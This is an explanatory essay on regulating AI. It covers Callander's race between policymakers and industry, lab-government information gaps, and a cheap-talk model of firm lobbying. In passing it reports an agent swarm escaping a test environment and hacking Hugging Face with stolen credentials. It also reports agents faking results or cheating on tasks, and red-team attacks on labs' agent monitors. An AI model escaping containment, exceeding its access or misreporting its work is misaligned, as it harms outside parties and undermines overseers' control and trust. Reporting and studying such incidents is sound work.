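# Regulating AI as a race between policymakers and a growing industry that knows more than they do

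## What is the race between policymakers and the AI industry?

Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have a timing problem. While a technology is new, the companies behind it are small and have few political allies, so a legislature could restrict them without much opposition. But at that stage nobody knows which restrictions would do more good than harm. Policymakers will eventually learn this from experience. By then the companies may be rich, employ many voters and fund election campaigns, and legislatures may be unable to pass the restrictions they have learned are needed.

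A month's trial of AI tutors in a few classrooms, for example, reveals little about how children are affected by learning to read and write with a chatbot always at hand. Finding out takes thousands of schools and several years. If the effects turn out to be bad, education ministries will already have signed contracts, teachers will have rebuilt their lessons around the product, and its makers will have a lobbying office in the capital.

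*Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) described AI regulation as a race "between policymakers and the rise of a new interest group". Policymakers are the legislators, presidents, ministers and agencies that set the rules. An interest group is an organised group that can deliver votes, money or support to politicians who serve its preferences. The policymakers are trying to learn how to regulate, and the industry can win the race just by growing, even if it isn't trying to beat anyone.

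Steven Callander, of Stanford's business school, wrote his five-page chapter for a volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. Agrawal, Gans and colleagues explain in the volume's *Introduction* that they mixed empirical studies and economic theory with "thought pieces" because the field is young and data are scarce. Callander's chapter is clearly a thought piece. It describes a mechanism and gives reasons to believe in it, but has no theorem or data. It doesn't estimate how fast either side is moving, so a reader cannot tell from it who is winning.

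### How the argument runs

Callander starts with a case where there is no race. If a technology is stable and policymakers already know the best rule, they can impose it before the industry gains any political strength. With AI, policymakers don't know the best rule, and the way they learn it causes the trouble.

He assumes that people discover a technology's harms mainly by using it. Economists call this learning by doing, and more use makes it faster. The alternative is learning by waiting, where evidence of harm arrives over time regardless of how much people use the technology. Laboratory research is the usual example. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess before products reach the market.

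If learning comes by doing, policymakers have to let the industry sell its products to find out what harms they cause. Sales make the industry grow, which gives it more of what politicians respond to, such as money and jobs. Callander assumes that politicians care about votes, since even public-spirited ones must win re-election. They can safely ignore voters who have not heard of an issue or will not vote based on it, but it is harder to ignore an industry that can deliver votes. So the sales that let policymakers learn what the rules should be also reduce their control over those rules.

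The race also gives later entrants a reason to copy the leading companies rather than try something different. The first companies in the market are also the first in politics, where they can lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach. Callander regards the resulting lock-in as pure waste.

Economists had already asked whether society can discover a harm before suffering it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favoured gradual adoption while society learns about the risks. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, showed that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially when society can scale the technology back afterwards. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that a regulator either release an AI system at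 once or try it out first and then release or withdraw it. That proposal assumes the regulator still has the power to withdraw a system after trying it out, whereas Callander asks whether policymakers will have that power by the time they know they need it.

Gans analyzes two separate cases, one where adoption is reversible and one where it is not, and treats each as a given fact about the technology. In Callander's account, as he notes, reversibility instead declines as the industry grows. This small change to the economics matters because a technology can start out easy to withdraw and become impossible to withdraw even if the technology itself stays the same.

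Slowing AI down may not help policymakers, a consequence Callander does not spell out. If policymakers' learning and the industry's political power both depended only on how much AI is used, slower growth would delay both equally, and the same side would still win. Delay helps policymakers only to the extent that some evidence emerges over time regardless of use. This fits the remedies Callander sketches, which mostly try to stop market success from turning into political power and leave the industry free to grow.

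### Why a small industry can outweigh a large public

Callander draws on the economist Mancur Olson to explain why a few companies would prevail over the millions of people whom a bad rule would hurt.

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that large groups of people with a common interest cannot be expected to act on it. Anyone in the group enjoys the result whether or not they helped to get it, and one person's help almost never decides the outcome, so a self-interested person leaves the work to others. Since everyone reasons the same way, nobody does it. Small groups can avoid this problem. Olson's *collective action* (2008), a dictionary entry on the same theory, compares an industry of two equal firms, where each firm gets half the benefit of any lobbying it pays for, with a group of a million, where each member gets a millionth of the benefit.

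Suppose a tax exemption is worth $500 million a year to an industry of two equal firms and costs 250 million people $4 each. The public loses $1 billion, twice what the firms gain. Yet either firm would spend $20 million on lobbyists to win its $250 million, even if the other paid nothing, while a citizen has little reason to spend an afternoon writing to a senator over $4.

Large groups do sometimes organise, but Olson found that the lasting ones rely on "selective incentives", rewards or penalties that fall on individuals according to whether they contributed. A union uses one when it makes membership a condition of employment. Consumers and taxpayers generally have no such incentives. Olson reported that in the United States of his day, 153 of the 421 trade associations in the metal products industry had fewer than 20 members, while about one consumer in 160,000 had joined the National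 Consumers' League. The frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, are few enough to count as a small group on any reading of the theory.

Still, Olson supports Callander less fully than the chapter implies. Callander credits him with the lesson that one should predict political outcomes from the strength of the interest groups on each side rather than from opinion polls. Political scientists had taken that approach well before 1965. Olson criticised them for assuming that groups with a shared interest would act on it, and his own theory is about which groups will do so.

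Olson thought a single industry has disproportionate power over matters peculiar to itself, such as a tariff or a tax loophole, because it is usually the only organised group involved. He thought business has no special advantage on questions that divide the whole country, where it faces unions and other large organisations. Some observers even called the support of the National Association of Manufacturers a "kiss of death". AI policy includes both kinds of question. An obscure technical standard resembles a tariff, while mass unemployment and the safety of children are national questions. If Olson was right, policymakers are more likely to lose Callander's race on rules that few voters notice.

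### The older dilemma of control

The timing problem is much older than modern AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, called it the dilemma of control in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about the harms and are able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but don't know what to change. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge writes in a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018).

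Collingridge used the car as an example. Engineers could easily have changed its design in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but the car had become very hard to change. He attributed this to entrenchment, which happens when other technologies come to depend on the first one, so that changing it means changing them too. He advised preferring "corrigible" technologies, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply.

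Croy objects that hardly any technology sits at either extreme, because knowledge comes in degrees. Forecasters could say far more about the electric car in 1990 than anyone could about the petrol car in 1908. The objection also applies to Callander, because policymakers already know some things about AI and could write some rules based on them.

Collingridge thought society loses control of a technology because changing it would mean rebuilding too much, whereas Callander argues that even an easy change may not happen, since the people who would lose by it can block it. Companies could switch off a chatbot feature in an afternoon, which makes it about as easy to correct as a technology can be. But policymakers still can't control it if the companies can defeat any bill that would require them to switch it off.

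This political reading is not entirely new either, though Callander does not cite Collingridge. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, restates the dilemma by attributing the failure of late control to "constituencies that have accreted around the technology". Genus and Stirling criticize Collingridge for paying too little attention to institutions, while acknowledging that he was aware of them. Callander's contribution is to combine the point about vested interests with the economics of learning, so that a single variable, the industry's growth, changes both knowledge and power.

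The history of the car is also a reason not to be too pessimistic. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road, but they did eventually start to clean them up. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives a reason that Callander leaves out: as harmful activities grow, it becomes easier to win the argument that they need controls, and engineers have time to show that the controls are affordable. Growth can therefore help regulators as well as the industry. The article says this depends on conditions that cars met, since scientists understood how exhaust fumes do harm and the damage built up slowly enough for late action to be worth taking. It lists as harder cases risks that depend on how people and governments respond to an innovation, and "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which is a fair description of general AI models.

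### Other races with similar names

In the news, "the AI race" usually means competition between companies or between countries, above all the United States and China. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), for example, describes a new economic model of firms competing to build artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Callander's race is between policymakers and the industry they make rules for.

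These races affect one another. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, though it never became law. Supporters warned that without the ban the country would lose to China, using fear of losing the race between countries as an argument for limiting regulation of the industry.

Lawyers speak of a "pacing problem", which Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes as technology moving too fast for laws and legal systems to keep up. A faster legislature would ease that problem but do little for the one Callander describes, since a legislature that doesn't know what to do may just pass the wrong rule sooner.

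Governments could also lose control without any lobbying. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that they may become unable to restrain AI, even if there is wide agreement that they should, because powerful chips have spread to too many places or AI systems have taken over AI research. Nobody knows when restraint would become impossible, so the paper recommends acting early. Callander's policymakers, by contrast, lose control while restraint is still physically possible.

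### Lacking information, lacking power and being captured

AI regulation can fail for different reasons, though people tend to blame ignorance, weakness or corruption without distinguishing much between them. Suppose a bill would require frontier labs to report dangerous incidents to the government. Legislators might never propose it because they don't know such incidents happen. They might know and draft a good bill, but lose the vote after an industry campaign. Or they might pass a bill whose reporting threshold the labs' lawyers have set so high that no incident ever reaches it. The public is equally unprotected in all three cases.

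The legislators who never propose the bill lack information. Frontier labs have some of it, and the difference between what the labs know about their models and what policymakers know is the information gap. Disclosure can narrow that gap, but it can't supply what the labs don't know either, such as how a generation of pupils will turn out. Callander's argument depends mostly on this shared ignorance.

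The legislators who lose the vote lack political power, which is the ability to get the rules they want or block the ones they don't. They know what they want and still want it, so more research will not help them.

The bill with the useless threshold is a case of regulatory capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), quoted in the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, defines capture as an industry deliberately acting to shift regulation, in law or in application, consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards its own. A captured agency may have full legal authority and excellent information, but use both to serve the industry instead of the public.

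*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely where an industry has concentrated resources and knows more than its regulators, and it counts AI among the prime examples. Legislators who don't understand a technology ask its makers to help draft the law, and the industry can then get the rules it wants without having to win a public fight.

Capture is also easy to allege. A weak rule may last for years because of the industry's influence, but Carpenter and Moss point out that inertia, genuine public support or the many veto points in American lawmaking can also keep it in place. Their best example is a letter of 1892 in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission, because in time it would come to share the railroads' views. The letter is good evidence of what Olney expected,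 but not of what the commission later did, yet scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission.

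## What do frontier AI developers know that governments do not?

Frontier labs know a good deal about AI that governments don't, because they build, test and use their models internally before anyone outside can use them. They know what their unreleased models can do, how those models were trained, how they scored in internal tests, what has gone wrong, how staff use AI to build more AI, and what the lab plans to do next.

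Much of what the public knows about these things comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. AI companies give METR access by agreement, so their terms limit what it can learn and publish.

### What outsiders can see, and when

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers, and the companies shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored the models. In return, any company could drop out partway through without METR telling anyone. A company could also remove non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the removal was highly relevant to the conclusions. No company could veto the whole report, which METR counted as progress.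 METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it resisted redactions.

Anyone who sees only public models can misjudge how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once in 2026 and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument fails once internal models are included. Companies sometimes announce what an unreleased model has done, but they decide which achievements to announce. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof.

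Outsiders usually don't see internal test results until a model is about to go on sale. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026 and published summaries. It has argued since January 2025 that pre-release testing is not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only the company's own staff are using it.

Labs guard their training methods because rivals could copy them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided figures on each stage of training and the computing power it used, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of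 the speed-up. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers of the public version can see METR's conclusion and roughly what is missing, but they can't check much of the reasoning.

The same research shows how much the labs use AI in their own work. Google told METR that its staff use AI in "almost all work that involves writing code", according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article on METR's findings. The labs' AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, often have much the same permissions as human employees, and METR knew of no company that strictly required people to oversee the agents' work. Hobbhahn cites a figure published by Anthropic that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Outsiders have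 to work inside a lab for a while to see more. METR sent a staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to attack the company's systems for monitoring agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Both exercises revealed vulnerabilities that were new to the companies' testers or to METR.

The public learns about developers' plans from former employees and, more recently, from filings required by financial law. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026), who used to forecast AI progress for OpenAI, told senators that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to automate AI research, and put the chance that they succeed by the end of 2028 at about 50%. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, in the filing that American companies make before selling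 shares to the public. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that the threshold means progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, judged from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

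Incidents are harder to keep private when they have a victim outside the company. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police, and OpenAI brought in METR, which published a detailed report in late August. Senators had to seek answers themselves, and Josh Hawley sent OpenAI a letter with 16 questions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Hawley also invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to a hearing on September 30, but Altman declined (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The senators heard from outsiders, including Hobbhahn, Kokotajlo and METR's president, who stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what people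 have observed AI systems doing (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

When an AI agent fakes a result or escapes a test without harming an outsider, there is no outside victim to report it. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers did this or otherwise acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody outside the labs can say how many more cases there are. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

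### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Everyone else had to judge the model from published evidence. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to do so in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* in June 2026, and concluded that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

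On June 9 Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, so the wait lasted about two months. Even then, safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so a researcher trying to test Fable 5's hacking ability could have ended up testing the weaker model instead.

Holding back a model that is good at hacking seems sensible, but it also keeps the model away from most of the researchers who could check whether the company has described it accurately. A government that wants to know whether such a restriction is justified or strict enough needs testers who can access the model before the public does.

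### What governments have built

Britain and the United States both have such testers. The British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, *From Principles to Rules*, 2024). It renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. That year the institute reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year.

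The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. In August of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release.

These arrangements are voluntary, because neither government gave its institute the legal power to demand access to models when it set the institute up. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to report serious incidents to the European AI Office.

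In a piece covered by Common Dreams, two experts, Arnold and Llerena, argued that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the break-in had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, and work with groups like METR.

Governments already rely for some of their knowledge on METR, a private organisation that has access to the labs only as long as the labs agree. METR says it is a partner of the British institute, gives technical help to the European AI Office and belongs to a consortium that NIST set up. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, around seven times what Congress set aside for the American institute in 2024.

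That dependence is partly a choice. Congress can issue subpoenas, and Mowshowitz backed a proposal to use one to get METR's full report on Anthropic. Fear of helping competitors is a good reason to keep training secrets out of a public document, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a legislature or agency that can read them in confidence.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees to explain what they are looking at. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out and gave no further details.

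The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' joint letter says he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

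The public accounts don't settle who is right. Labs do have secrets that outsiders must protect, and METR (2026) describes sorting what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. But even if OpenAI's version is correct, employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators less. The three researchers said they feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. Some cooperation continued despite the dispute, and METR published the results of its three-week exercise at OpenAI on October 22.

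### Is the gap widening?

METR's main measure of progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that a model completes half the time. METR's November report on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), found that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

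At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, and any delay in getting information matters more. For example, Anthropic issued a report on the risks of automated research in February 2026, and METR published its review on May 8. If models improved at the pace METR measured in November, horizons grew by more than half between the report and the review.

Kinniment and colleagues also found that capabilities are getting harder to measure. One difficulty is that timing a task that takes a person 20 hours means finding skilled people and paying them to do it. In an earlier version of the test, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the figures to allow for uncertainty about human times. The trend proved more reliable than any single model's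 score. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Equal multiples in time horizon may not mean equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Models also cheated in 16% of the successful runs on the hardest tasks in METR's spring study.

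Work that a computer cannot mark is the hardest to measure. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for policy because choosing a research direction also takes judgement, and taking over a lab's research will be harder for a model that lacks it.

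The labs can watch their models do real work, which gives them evidence that public tests don't. That evidence can suggest that AI is less capable than public estimates imply. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google had released on AI use inside their companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. A government that relied on the extrapolations alone might overreact, so it needs the internal data whether AI is more or less capable than public estimates suggest.

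Nobody has measured the information gap, but it has probably widened overall. It narrowed in some respects in 2026, when labs gave METR more access and editorial independence than before and published some figures on their internal use of AI. Outsiders now get more documents, but models change more between one document and the next, and a growing share of the work happens inside the labs, where outsiders can see it only if invited.

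### What the labs don't know either

Even the labs don't fully understand their own situation. Anthropic argued in its February report that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because other evidence had appeared since. METR saw far more for the autumn assessment, but its researchers and Anthropic's were still very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and a government with the complete file would have been unsure too.

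In 2024, Schuett and colleagues assumed that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. They listed as a separate assumption that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood. Testing institutes and subpoenas can help regulators get information, but they help much less with risks that nobody understands yet.

Labs mostly can't tell from their own data how AI affects society. A lab can count how many pupils use its chatbot, but that doesn't show whether those pupils would have learned to write better without it. *Law Proofing the Future* borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no legislature can gather all the knowledge needed for good detailed rules, because that knowledge is scattered among people in particular places and keeps changing. The article uses this to argue against special laws for AI. But labs can't gather all that knowledge either, so the argument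 is no reason to leave the decisions to them. On some questions governments are better placed than labs, since they run schools and collect exam results, tax records and employment figures. They could compare places that adopt AI early with places that adopt it late, and wouldn't need a lab's permission, though they would still have to wait for people to use the technology.

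## Can regulators rely on what AI firms tell them?

A regulator who can't look inside a company can still ask it questions, but every company that can answer has a financial stake in the decision. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) uses a formal model to work out which companies a regulator should believe. In the model, a regulator can trust the market's dominant company when it recommends a new technology, but learns almost nothing when that company's challengers recommend it. The advice also becomes less useful as the number of challengers grows.

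### How the model works

One firm, the incumbent, dominates an existing market, and the other firms, the entrants, earn nothing from it. Every firm has developed its own product from a new technology, and a regulator must either approve the technology or keep the status quo. If the regulator approves it, the firm with the best new product takes the whole market and earns a profit equal to the product's quality.

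Approving a new product also puts the old one at risk. Callander and Li give the example of self-driving cars that coordinate their movements, which would work well only if human drivers stayed off some roads. So the best new product can turn out worse than the one it replaces.

The regulator wants the public to have a good product and doesn't mind who makes it. But if the winning product falls below a certain quality, the regulator suffers an extra loss that the firm doesn't share, because the harm mostly falls on society. The firms know how good every product is, while the regulator knows only how likely a product is to be good or bad.

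Firms can only recommend a decision or keep quiet. Economists call such recommendations cheap talk, because a firm gives up nothing by making them and nobody can check them. Cheap talk can still be believable if the speaker has no reason to lie. A taxi driver, for example, believes a passenger who names a destination, because the passenger gains nothing by naming the wrong one.

The incumbent is believable because it has existing profits to lose. It recommends approval only if it would win the new market with a product better than its present one, in which case the public gains too. An entrant earns nothing under the status quo, so it recommends approval whenever its product is the best of the new ones, even if all of them are harmful. The regulator can infer from an entrant's recommendation who would win the market, but not whether the product is any good.

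The incumbent never recommends a harmful technology, but it also fails to recommend some good ones. If an entrant has the best new product, approval would wipe out the incumbent's profits, so the incumbent recommends the status quo however much the public would gain. The regulator can't tell whether the incumbent is objecting because the product is bad or because it is a good product from a rival.

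### Why more competitors can mean fewer approvals

Callander and Li don't specify the odds, but a simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each firm's new product has an even chance of beating the status quo, independently of the others, and the regulator approves a product only if the incumbent vouches for it.

With n firms, the chance that every new product is worse than the status quo is 0.5ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is better is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. All the firms are equally likely to have the best product, so the incumbent has a 1/n chance of having it. The chance of approval is therefore (1 − 0.5ⁿ)/n.

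| Number of firms | Chance that some product beats the status quo | Chance of approval | Chance that the public misses a better product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% | 77.5% |

With five firms, at least one almost certainly has a better product, yet the regulator approves less than a fifth of the time. If the regulator won't risk any harm, the chance of approval falls towards zero as more firms join, even though the best product keeps improving.

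The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that entrants have more incentive to innovate than an incumbent, because they have no existing profits to lose. Callander and Li accept this, but point out that a regulator can't believe entrants for the same reason. So as long as the regulator depends on the incumbent's word, the public would be better off if the regulator banned the entrants and gave the incumbent a monopoly. In the five-firm case, this would raise the chance of approval from 19% to 50%. It would look like regulatory capture, even though the regulator would be doing the best it could for the public with the information it had.

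### When approval becomes the default

So far the regulator has assumed that the technology is probably not worth the risk unless the incumbent recommends it. Enough competition can change that assumption, because the best of many products is more likely to be good than the only one available.

Suppose the status quo is worth 10, half of all new products are worth less than that, and any winner worth less than 10 does society a further 100 in harm. If most products are modest and a few are excellent, with quality following an exponential distribution, approval with two firms is worth about −3 on average, so the regulator blocks the technology unless the incumbent recommends it. With three firms, approval is worth about 14, so the regulator approves unless someone gives a reason not to. If the further harm were 1,000, the regulator would need six firms to approve by default.

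After the switch, the incumbent can no longer stop a harmful technology if an entrant would win the market with it. That entrant lobbies for approval, and the regulator, having learned nothing about quality, keeps to the default. The regulator departs from the default only when no entrant lobbies. Entrants always lobby when they could win the market, so if none does, the incumbent would win it. If the incumbent still objects, its product must be worse than before.

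With three firms, all the new products are worse than the status quo 12.5% of the time. The regulator finds out only if the incumbent has the best of them, which happens in a third of those cases. It therefore blocks the technology about 4% of the time and approves a harmful one about 8% of the time. Adding the third firm raises the chance of approval from 37.5% to about 96%, and the regulator's typical mistake is now to approve something harmful.

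This half of the paper is probably more relevant to AI, since frontier labs have generally been able to release models without a regulator's prior approval. But its optimistic result may not apply to AI. As the number of firms grows, the chance that the winning product is harmful falls almost to zero, but only because the paper assumes that the quality of each firm's product is independent of the others'. Callander and Li concede that the risk could remain if some uncertainty is common to all the products. Frontier labs train similar models in similar ways, so if one model has a dangerous flaw, its rivals may well have it too.

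### Getting more out of the incumbent

Callander and Li suggest three ways to improve the regulator's information, and mostly study them for a regulator who won't risk any harm.

The regulator could promise the incumbent a temporary monopoly over the new technology. Suppose the incumbent earns 10 a year now and could earn 20 with the new technology, but would lose the market as soon as a better rival could enter. If it values each year's profit at 90% of the previous year's, it will recommend approval for seven years of protection but not for six. If it could earn only 12 with the new technology, it would need 18 years. The regulator doesn't know how much the incumbent could earn, so it has to guess how long the monopoly should last. The incumbent will stay silent if the monopoly is too short, and a monopoly that is too long keeps the better product off the market. The arrangement resembles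 a patent, except that it rewards the company that is about to lose the market. It also looks risky in light of Callander's later argument about political power, because the incumbent may be able to use its monopoly profits to lobby for an extension.

Opening the existing market to competition would help in a different way. The incumbent is credible only because it is winning under the status quo, so an entrant that beat it there would replace it as the only credible firm and would have a better product. This works best when a firm that does well in the old market is also likely to do well in the new one. Callander and Li find that the regulator may still prefer a monopoly if the new technology is far better than the old and success in one market does little to predict success in the other.

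Takeovers would have the largest effect. The incumbent could buy the entrant with the best product and then truthfully recommend approval. In the five-firm case, approval would rise from 19% to 97%, because the regulator would hear about every improvement. But an entrant that can't win approval alone has no bargaining power, so in the model it sells for nothing. Callander and Li acknowledge that entrants who expected this would never develop the product, so the takeover price would have to be higher for the scheme to work.

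### The FM radio case

Callander and Li's main historical example is FM radio, which Edwin Armstrong patented in 1933 and which removed most of the static heard on AM. The incumbent, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), controlled the NBC network and important AM patents. In their account, based on a history by Tim Wu, RCA told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that FM would interfere with AM and with early television. The FCC cited these untestable claims when it restricted FM, and the public went without the better technology for well over a decade.

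Archival work by Slotten (1996), in *Rainbow in the Sky*, supports part of this. In June 1936 an RCA executive who had recently been the FCC's chief engineer briefed the commission on high-frequency broadcasting and left out the extensive FM tests that RCA had sponsored. The model predicts this kind of omission. But it can't have caused the FCC's decision to give FM only four channels and experimental television eight, because the FCC made that decision in May.

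Later events fit the model less well because Armstrong, the entrant, persuaded the regulator with documents, which entrants in the model don't have. In 1940 he disclosed confidential RCA engineering reports about FM that the company had not shown the FCC four years earlier. Slotten says the reports helped convince the commission's new chairman, who also saw FM as a way to limit RCA's dominance. The FCC gave FM 40 channels and permission to operate commercially.

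In 1945 the FCC moved FM to a higher band, which made existing equipment obsolete. Armstrong blamed the AM and television interests, yet Time's *More Air for FM*, published while the FCC was still deciding, listed RCA and NBC among the opponents of the move. The FCC favoured it because it expected sunspots to cause interference in the old band. Slotten sees some truth in the story that big business suppressed FM, but thinks the search for conspiracies has hidden a more complicated history. According to Radio World, another historian, Gary Frost, disputes the belief that RCA did everything it could to kill FM. The FM case is good evidence that incumbents keep quiet about rival technologies, but weaker evidence that regulators listen only to incumbents.

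### Who is the incumbent in AI?

Callander and Li give Google as an example, which dominated internet search when generative AI arrived. But in most of the markets that AI might disrupt, the frontier labs are entrants. A lab that sells an AI tutor or an AI lawyer has no old tutoring or legal business to lose, so under the model its assurances shouldn't persuade anyone.

In the model, the incumbent is credible because it has something to lose and knows how good the new products are. Schools, publishers and law firms also have something to lose, but a law firm, for example, generally knows much less about an AI system than the lab that built it. For most uses of AI, the people with a reason to be careful and the people with the knowledge work for different organisations. Google is unusual in having both an old business at risk and a frontier lab.

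Labs become incumbents once they earn large profits from current models. If an established lab warns a regulator about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the warning may be sincere and correct. But because open-weight models compete with its own, the lab would have a reason to give the warning even if they were safe.

Callander and Li admit that it is hard to prove AI companies have misled policymakers. As evidence that companies are willing to do so, they cite the 2023 statement by OpenAI's board that its chief executive was "not consistently candid". The board was complaining about what he had told it, so the statement is at best indirect evidence about what OpenAI tells regulators.

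The result also depends on how firms behave when they have nothing at stake. If there are at least three firms, the same assumptions allow an outcome in which all of them tell the truth. The regulator ignores any single firm that contradicts the others, so no firm can gain by lying alone. Callander and Li set this outcome aside because it requires firms that will lose either way to lobby for a competitor's product, and they think such firms wouldn't lobby at all. That seems reasonable for companies, but academics and campaigners often lobby without a product to sell, and the model leaves them out.

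In the outcome Callander and Li selected, competition generally leads companies to reveal less. This matters because Callander later hoped that competing AI companies would reveal more of what they know through lobbying. His hope makes more sense if rivals can produce evidence against one another, as Armstrong did against RCA.

### Evidence that regulators can check

Callander and Li say their model doesn't apply where firms can give the regulator verifiable information, or where small experiments can reveal the harm. AI evaluations and audits provide some of both. If a trusted test could show that a product was safe, entrants with safe products would ask to take it, and the regulator could suspect that firms that refused had unsafe products. Entrants would no longer need an existing business for the regulator to believe them.

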